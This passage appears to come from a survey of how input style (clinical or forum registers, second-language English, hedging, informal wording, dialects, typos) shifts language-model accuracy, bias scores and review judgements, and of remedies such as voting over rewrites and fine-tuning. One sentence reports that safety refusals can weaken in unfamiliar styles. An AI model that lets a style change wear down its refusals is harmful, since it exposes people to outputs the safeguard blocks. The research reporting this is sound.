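The average drop was 0.095, and clinical notes were the hardest register for all four models. Damaged rewrites probably didn't cause the drop, because the average barely changed when Mishra and colleagues removed the questions whose wrong answer a model judge considered unfaithful to the original. The drop was 0.079 when Gemini 3 Flash did the rewriting.

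Part of the loss came from training the probe on only one register. Training it on a mix of all four raised its score on the other three by 0.061 on average. Changing the source of the questions lowered the score more than changing their style did. The textbook probe lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on a set of Indian entrance-exam questions.

The smaller models look less robust on real forum questions than on machine-written text. Gemma 2 2B had the smallest drop on the machine-written registers, but its probe was barely better than guessing on the forum questions. The forum questions also differ from exam questions in subject and origin, so style can't account for all of this. Still, a tester who used only machine-written text would have wrongly picked Gemma 2 2B as the most robust model.

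AUROC measures only whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but a warning system also needs a fixed cutoff. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A cutoff chosen on textbook questions could therefore be useless on clinical notes, even if the probe still ranks the answers fairly well.

### Fluent second-language English and hedged claims

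In their peer-review study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues examine fluency and confidence separately. The table shows the percentage of the 504 papers for which each reviewer scored one version higher than the other; the rest were ties.

| Reviewer | First-language higher | Second-language higher | Confident higher | Hesitant higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
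| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

All six reviewers scored the confident version higher significantly more often, but none of the differences between first- and second-language English was statistically significant. The researchers checked that the first- and second-language versions were different enough to produce an effect. When they told GPT-5.5 to give weight to linguistic style, it favoured the first-language version almost seven times as often as the second-language one.

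Language could still have a small effect. The first-language papers contained slightly more hedges than the second-language ones (2.3 per 1,000 words against 1.5), and hedges lower scores, so the extra hedges could have cancelled out a weak preference for first-language writing. In a smaller test with 126 papers, all written confidently, GPT-5.5 scored the first-language version higher 13% of the time and the second-language version higher 4% of the time.

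Hedges affected the scores more than boosters did. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing boosters such as "clearly" significantly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

Hedging a claim can make models more likely to judge it supported, even when the evidence refutes it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* covers 788 scientific claims, each paired with a table or figure that supports it and an altered copy that refutes it. The researchers asked 11 open models ten times whether the evidence supported each claim. Correcting the grammar or improving the fluency made little difference. Making the tone more cautious raised the share of "supported" answers for every model, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2 to 9 when it refuted it.

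Accuracy mostly stayed the same because the models usually gave the same verdict in nearly all ten runs, so a shift of a few points was too small to change the majority. But a cautious rewrite changed between 4% and 16% of individual verdicts, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy could change more for claims a model is less certain about.

A hedge weakens a claim, so in both results the models may have been responding to the change in meaning rather than to the style. "Sales rose by roughly 30%" is true in more situations than "sales rose by 30%", which makes it easier to support but less impressive. The fact-checking researchers tested this by removing the rewrites with a hedge just before a number or a comparison, which were about a quarter of the cautious ones. The shift hardly changed for Qwen3-VL 8B, the model they checked. But people judged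 that the remaining cautious rewrites had kept their meaning only 78% of the time, so a change in content could still be part of the cause.

### Bias scores that change with the wording

Style can also affect tests of bias. CrowS-Pairs is a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other changes the group being described. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

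In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) rewrote these sentences in formal and informal English and scored eight older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Three people checked each rewrite against the original and corrected it unless all three agreed that the meaning was the same.

Informal wording lowered every model's average bias score by 4 to 8 points, and formal wording also lowered it, by 2 to 8 points. As in the peer-review study, some of the drop probably comes from the rewriting itself.

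Adding a phrase such as "It's worth noting that:" is a cleaner test because it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Such phrases changed the average score by less than two points, but had larger effects on some kinds of bias. One raised OPT-6.7B's score for sexual orientation by 14 points, though the percentages are consistent with a set of only 84 pairs, which would make the net change only 12 pairs.

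A second test, WinoBias, compares a model's accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs with its accuracy on sentences that contradict them. On one type of sentence, adding "It's important to acknowledge that:" widened the gap from 11 points to 24 for OPT-13B, but only from 24 to 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. OPT-13B looks much less biased than Llama 3.1 8B without the phrase, but about equally biased with it. Bias comparisons between models should therefore use several wordings and report the range.

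### Which effects are large?

The studies use different scales, so their results can't be ranked exactly. The table lists the main effects alongside the evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

| Study | Change of style | Effect | Was the meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Beginner's English in maths problems | Accuracy down 19 to 22 points | In 60–73% of rewrites |
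| Liu and colleagues | Heavy typing errors in maths problems | Accuracy down 6 to 19 points | In 63% of rewrites |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Colourful wording in patients' messages | Home-care advice changed 13 points more often | Researchers checked by hand |
| Mishra and colleagues | Other registers in medical questions | AUROC down 0.06 to 0.13 | Same result without doubtful rewrites |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Fluent second-language English in papers | No clear effect | Automatic measures only |
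| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Hesitant wording in papers | Confident version scored higher 1.3 to 7 times as often | Automatic measures only |

Accuracy falls most on the rewrites with the weakest evidence that they kept the original meaning. Among the better-checked results, accuracy falls moderately in the medical probes.

Second-language English lowered scores on maths problems by 20 points but had almost no effect in peer review. This may be because the maths problems imitated beginners' mistakes, while the papers stayed fluent and grammatical. A maths problem also becomes unsolvable if one quantity is missing, whereas a reviewer can still assess a paper after a few sentences have changed.

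Fluent changes of style sometimes matter more than spelling errors. In the patients' messages, colourful wording changed the advice almost twice as often as typing errors did. In DecodingTrust, misspellings lowered GPT-4's score by less than a point, while biblical English lowered it by about ten. The amount of noise matters too. In the maths problems, the lightest typing errors lowered GPT-5.2's score by 1.3 points and the heaviest by 5.8.

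Stronger models are steadier under some changes of style but not others. They coped much better with misspelt maths problems, but not with hedging. In the fact-checking study, the average shift caused by a cautious tone grew from 3.8 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL model to 5.5 for the largest. This would make sense if stronger models are better at working out garbled words but also more responsive to what the wording implies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias scores are more sensitive to style in larger models, but their results are mixed. The drop under informal wording was larger in the bigger of two Llama 2 models and smaller in the biggest OPT model. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or any newer model.

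### Lower accuracy and unequal treatment

A model's decisions can often differ between two versions of a paper without favouring first- or second-language writers. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the first-language version of 11.1% of papers and only the second-language version of 10.9%, so its decision differed between versions for 22% of papers. Much of this difference is probably chance, because its scores also varied a lot when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. This inconsistency is a good reason not to let the model decide alone, but it is not evidence of bias against second-language writers.

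Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently favored confident writing when it reviewed papers. For 21.0% of papers, it accepted the confident version and rejected the hesitant one, and for 2.8% it did the reverse. A writer who hedges would be at a disadvantage, even though nobody can say which review score was correct. This could affect some groups more than others, because linguists have found that first- and second-language writers express certainty differently.

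Models can also treat people unequally when every message has the same fault. After Gourabathina and colleagues inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. When the researchers removed all mentions of gender, the advice still differed between patients the model classified as women and those it classified as men. The chatbots that wrote plainer job applications in response to wording associated with women are a similar case, although job applications can't be scored as right or wrong.

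To detect unequal treatment, a tester therefore has to record how many answers changed, the direction of each change and who would write in that style. Typing errors and extra spaces are also a crude substitute for real writing. Gourabathina and colleagues used them partly to represent patients with limited English, but such patients may also choose different words, leave out details or describe symptoms in ways that adding typos and spaces would not reproduce.

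## Making performance steadier across styles

If a model really does worse in some styles, users can change the text before giving it to the model, and anyone with access to the weights can train the model on more styles. Changing the text also works for models available only through an API, which lets users send requests to a model running on a company's computers.

### Voting over several rewrites

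Test-time augmentation gives a classifier several chances to understand the same text. O’Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, used it in this form:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the input.
2. The classifier labels the original and the four rewrites.
3. A program takes a majority vote over the five labels, or averages the five sets of probabilities and picks the most probable label.

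Here is an invented tweet that praises a film, with invented probabilities:

| Version | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "ngl expected trash, left crying 10/10" | 0.20 | negative |
| "I expected a bad film but left in tears. Ten out of ten." | 0.90 | positive |
| "I thought it would be poor, but it moved me to tears. 10/10." | 0.85 | positive |
| "I expected rubbish and left the cinema crying." | 0.10 | negative |
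| "I expected little, but the film made me cry. Full marks." | 0.80 | positive |

The vote is three to two for "positive", and the average probability is 0.57, so both methods correct the mistake. But the third rewrite lost the rating, and if another had lost it too, the vote would have been reversed.

How much a vote helps depends on how accurate each label is and whether the mistakes are related. If each of the five labels were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If the classifier misread every version of the same 20% of texts, voting would not improve accuracy. If each label were right only 40% of the time and the mistakes were independent, voting would lower accuracy to 32%.

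In practice, voting helps much less than it would if errors were independent. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn 7,600 news items into social media posts. BERT, a small older language model that they had trained on the original news, then sorted items into four topics, scoring 94.4% on the news and 88.6% on the posts. Voting raised the score on the posts to 89.8%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Nobody checked all the posts, and GPT-3.5 sometimes invented details, such as an "#Olympics2021" hashtag on a much older swimming report, but such errors matter little when sorting by topic.

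These figures come from the better of two rewriting prompts, which gave the rewriter 16 unlabelled texts from the classifier's training data to imitate. With this prompt, BERT gained 4.3 points on average over sentiment, toxicity and news topics, and the larger T5 gained 2.8. Falcon, a chat-style model with 7 billion parameters, lost 3.0. But Falcon had scored only 26% on the posts before rewriting, about what guessing among four topics would give, so it was a poor test of the method. Despite the overall gains, the method introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected on negative texts in the sentiment task, which would be a problem for a company looking for complaints.

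To save money, O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the texts that BERT was unsure about. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of its label probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. On the news posts, this meant rewriting fewer than 4% of the texts, and it kept 0.7 of the 1.2 points gained. It cannot help when a classifier misreads an unfamiliar style with confidence.

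### How much of the gain comes from rewording?

A vote over five rewrites also gives the model five attempts, which could help even without any rewording. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) separated the two effects by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Asking the same question several times raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and rewording it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, so about half the gain came from repetition alone.

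Adding typing errors made the answers disagree more often than rewording did, but gained only about 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful only when the changed versions keep their meaning. Their worked example is less convincing because they record a three-to-two vote for the right answer, but only two rewordings of the question, which was about tariffs, led Haiku to that answer. The original and the other two rewordings led it to the same wrong answer, so the vote should be three to two for the wrong one.

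The gain shrinks as models improve. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, it looked like this:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote over rewordings (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.75 | 82.50 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.50 | 87.50 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.25 | 88.50 | 0.25 |

Opus's gain from voting was one question out of 400. Voting multiplied the cost by two to six, and Haiku with voting still did worse than one attempt by Sonnet, so paying for a better model may make more sense. These questions were in ordinary language, and voting could help more with text in an unfamiliar style, but it is unlikely to help a current frontier model much.

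### Rewriting everything into one plain style

A cheaper idea is to rewrite each text once, into a style that the classifier knows well. Madine (2024), in *Bridging Distribution Gap via Semantic Rewriting with LLMs to Enhance OOD Robustness*, calls this Semantic Rewriting. It has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the training texts, here 9,000 Amazon reviews, in a concise and formal style.
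2. A small classifier, here BERT's successor RoBERTa, learns the task from the rewrites.
3. The same language model rewrites every new text before the classifier reads it.

The table gives accuracy in percent on three labels (positive, neutral and negative), so guessing would score 33%. The last row shows a variant without training, in which the rewriter imitated Amazon reviews and the model labelled only the rewrites.

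| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original texts | 82.6 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 40.2 |
| RoBERTa, Semantic Rewriting | 84.9 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, original texts | 78.6 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, rewrites imitating Amazon reviews | 64.5 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 52.9 |

A gain of 27 points on tweets is very large given that the method's prompt asks for a sentence that is "neutral in tone" and free of personal anecdotes, and "neutral" is one of the task's labels. The classifier may have learned from the rewritten training reviews that even faint praise counts as positive. Much of the gain may also come from the rewriter, because a language model that understands a slangy tweet can put the tweet's opinion into plain words, which RoBERTa then only has to recognise. Llama 2 70B scored within four points of the method on tweets with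 no training for the task and no rewriting. If a capable language model is already available to rewrite the text, it is simpler to ask that model for the label.

In the last row, Amazon reviews were rewritten in their own style. This should have had no effect, but accuracy fell by 14 points, so the rewriting itself must have lowered it. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly the same prompt and saw gains with BERT and T5, perhaps because they used several rewrites and kept the original text as one of the five votes.

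### Finding the scientific paper behind a tweet

Schreieder and Färber (2025), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2025*, tested one-off rewriting on a search task. Given a tweet that mentions a COVID-19 study without naming it, a system has to find the study by searching the titles and abstracts of 7,718 papers. Tweets and abstracts differ greatly in style, so Schreieder and Färber tried making each more like the other. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the tweets in four ways (a formal tweet, a scientific claim, a 150-word abstract and a question) and the abstracts in three (a more formal abstract, a summary and a tweet).

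They ran every combination on 15 search systems. One of these, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Seven others compare embeddings, so they can match texts that share few words. The remaining seven combine BM25 with one of those embedding systems. The score is the mean reciprocal rank over $N$ tweets:

$$\mathrm{MRR@5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

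A tweet scores 1 if the right paper ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, and 0 if the paper is not in the top five. The table shows results for four of the systems on 1,400 tweets, with the abstracts left unchanged.

| System | Original tweet | Formal tweet | Scientific claim | Abstract | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.558 | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.458 | 0.493 |
| E5-Large | 0.657 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.611 | 0.632 |
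| BM25 with GritLM-7B | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| GritLM-7B | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.665 | 0.669 |

Making the tweets formal helped 12 of the 15 systems, but that count overstates the evidence because eight of the 12 use BM25, which gains when a rewriter removes hashtags and tidies the words it matches. Of the seven systems that use only embeddings, four improved, all by less than 0.01. GritLM-7B, the best system overall, did best on the original tweets, though it scored only 0.0025 lower on the formal version, a difference too small to mean much.

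More ambitious rewriting did more harm. Turning a tweet into a full abstract brings its style closest to the papers, but the rewriter must pad out one or two sentences, and this lowered BM25's score by 0.10. The question format was meant to suit systems trained on questions and answers, such as E5-Large, but it lowered that score too. Rewriting the papers was worse still. When Llama turned the abstracts into tweets of at most 280 characters, BM25's score on the original tweets fell to 0.249, presumably because the abstracts lost many of the details that identify a paper.

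A few weak systems did benefit. Specter, which specialises in scientific papers, rose from 0.073 to 0.187 with scientific claims and tweet-like papers, but remained far behind the rest. Some of GritLM-7B's results on rewritten papers are probably copying errors, because the same four scores appear for all three styles.

Replacing BM25 with GritLM-7B raised the score by 0.154, about seven times the gain from keeping BM25 and making the tweets formal. Schreieder and Färber used GritLM-7B without rewriting the tweets in a public competition, where they scored 0.59 on new tweets and came 12th of 31 teams. They did not report how rewriting would have affected that score.

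### What rewriting removes

In one of the tweets in this experiment, the writer puts "are old" and "died soon anyway" in quotation marks to distance themselves from people who play down COVID deaths. The formal version drops the quotation marks but still begins with "Myth:", so the irony survives. A search system would hardly need the irony, but a classifier that has to decide what the writer believes would have one less clue. The question version is only about how many years of life the victims lost on average, and it omits the writer's opinion.

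Rewriting a message can just as easily remove its urgency. An emergency desk might receive "HELP water coming in FAST 3 kids upstairs", which a rewriter could turn into "Water is entering the property, and three children are on the upper floor." This version keeps the facts about the children but omits the call for help and the speed of the water.

A model asked to correct an essay's grammar can also change its argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student wrote that, because the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models were also given a teacher's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some of the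 changes.

Rewriting can also obscure the writer's personal voice. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) quotes a Chinese student's essay on a smoking ban: "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." The researchers found that AI revisions of such essays replaced the students' personal stance with impersonal academic English. Van Nuenen found a similar shift in personal stories, whose rewrites described events from a greater distance and gave fewer explicit reasons for them.

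An automatic check of meaning may miss all this. The average embedding similarity between van Nuenen's rewrites and their originals was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. If the task depends on tone, a tester should check tone directly, using yes-or-no questions like those described earlier for damaged tests.

Rewriting a prompt can also fail to replace dialect words. *DialectGen* (2025) examined models that generate images and videos from text, and tried translating dialect prompts into standard American English first. This improved results by at most 6.8%. The rewriter often kept the dialect word, such as "dai", Indian English for a midwife, so the image model still could not interpret it.

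### Training on more styles

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared rewriting with training on the same task. They trained Mistral 7B to work out what a customer wanted from the first message of a chat. The training set was 13,000 messages to human staff, and the test set was 1,357 messages to chatbots, which tend to be blunter and less grammatical. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two more versions of the training messages, one terse and one longer and more courteous. In the terse version, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

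| Remedy | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on terse versions only | −2.6% |
| Train on courteous versions only | −1.8% |
| Train on originals and both versions | +2.9% |
| Keep the old model and rewrite blunt messages politely | −1.9% |

These are relative changes, so if the old model had scored 80%, the best remedy would have brought it to about 82.3%. Training on terse messages alone made the model worse, even though they were closer to the test data. Zhang and Yu attribute this to the narrow range of styles, but the rewrites may also have lost some of the customers' meaning. The mixed training set was also three times as large as the others, and without a larger set in a single style, it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety.

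*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) provides better evidence for variety. It also concerns recognising what a customer wants, but with training dialogues written entirely by machine. Varying the style of the dialogues helped both of the small models tested, while varying their topics helped only one, and only slightly. The researchers think varied styles helped because they keep a model from learning spurious links between style and label, like the earlier one between capitals and anger. Asking for a style when generating a dialogue worked better than restyling it afterwards.

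Changing the pretraining text helps less. *BeyondWeb* (2025) raised the share of conversational text, such as forum answers and customer support, from under 4% to 50% while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Accuracy on general benchmarks rose by at most 0.9 points, with little further gain after the share passed 20%.

Machine rephrasing of web pages could reduce the variety of styles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses encyclopedic and question-and-answer formats, which give a model little practice with slang. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), rewritten pages contained fewer different word pairs than the same number of raw pages. A developer who wants robustness to style should therefore add rephrased text to the original pages instead of replacing them.

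Style coverage also matters for safety training. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that refusals can weaken in styles the safety data did not cover, and that adding a few safety examples in matching styles helped.

### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

A model can understand a customer's dialect and still reply only in standard English. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, tested which stages of training affect each ability. They started with three small open models and trained them in three stages:

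1. Further pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican.
2. Fine-tuning on examples of good replies.
3. Preference training, which rewards some replies over others. They compared three methods, called DPO, GRPO and GSPO.

One version of the process fine-tuned the model on ordinary replies and added a mixture of dialects only at the third stage. The other targeted a single dialect (Australian, Indian or Northern British) in both later stages, using a program to add dialect grammar to the replies.

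The table shows how the models trained on the mixture performed on tests of text understanding. GLUE is in standard English, VALUE converts the same kind of tasks into African American English, and the sentiment test uses Australian, Indian and British English. The last column gives the range across the three preference methods.

| Model and test | Start | Further pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
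|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6–64.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8–66.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 90.1–90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9–49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 42.8–44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 85.1–85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0–52.6 |
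| Gemma 3 4B, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 43.4–45.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 78.5–84.4 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on dialect. Llama ended about where it began on VALUE and slightly worse on sentiment, and Gemma got worse on both. All three lost accuracy in standard English. This training is therefore an unreliable way to make a model understand more kinds of English, and it lowers accuracy for the users the model already served well. Most of the changes came from the first two stages, and preference training usually moved the scores by a point or two.

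Writing in a dialect went better. Painter and colleagues gave 25 casual questions, such as what can brighten up a rough day, to a standard Llama model and to versions fine-tuned on a single dialect. Two people familiar with each dialect then compared the replies. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned model's replies more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British. The figure for Australian English was 48%, but those two judges hardly agreed with each other.

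In the preference stage, GRPO and GSPO rewarded replies partly for the number of dialect features that a classifier found in them. GRPO raised that number most, yet the judges rated its replies the least dialectal of the three methods. A reply can contain many listed dialect features without sounding like a real speaker. For example, one GRPO reply from Qwen described decisions that "align with me core values", which puts a Northern "me" into corporate English.

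According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), later training makes ordinary chat models reply in standard language however the user writes, though they can still produce dialect features. One measure of how far replies take on a user's informal style fell from 0.413 before this training to 0.009 after it, but formal requests still received more formal replies. A test that only counts correct labels would not show any of this, so reply style has to be measured separately.

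### Choosing a remedy

When only an API is available, a stronger model is the first thing to try. In the test by Kozodoi and colleagues, moving from Haiku to Sonnet gained 5.75 points, about twice the 2.75 points gained by voting with Haiku. If a stronger model is too expensive, voting is safer than a single rewrite because the answer to the original message still counts as a vote. If the extra calls cost 0.5p per message, each additional correct answer from voting with Haiku costs about 18p, which is cheap if an error costs £5. With Opus, voting gained only 0.25 points, so each additional correct answer costs £2.

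A rewrite applied to every message also has to justify itself on the messages that never needed it. If a share $q$ of messages is in the difficult style, and rewriting gains $g$ points on those but loses $l$ points on the rest, the overall change is

$$\Delta = qg - (1-q)l$$

If 5% of messages are in a difficult style, and accuracy rises by 8 points on those but falls by 1 point on the rest, overall accuracy falls by 0.55 points. Rewriting only the difficult messages would avoid this loss, but *DialectGen* points out that real systems cannot reliably tell whether a prompt is in a dialect.

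If the weights are available and the task is narrow, fine-tuning on a mixture of styles is probably the better choice. The mixture should include the original texts, and people should check a sample of the restyled ones for damage. After training, the developer should test the model on standard English, to catch losses like those in *DiaLLM*. The developer should also test it on genuine messages in a style left out of training, because the model may have learned only to read one rewriter's imitations. Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before launch, whereas voting adds a cost to every message.

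Doing nothing is best when the flip rate on restyled texts is barely above the model's ordinary variation, when relabelling suggests that the test is flawed, or when the style is part of the message. For example, if a desk sorts calls for help by urgency, a rewriter that makes them all sound calm removes information the model needs. The money would be better spent on sending unclear messages to a person.
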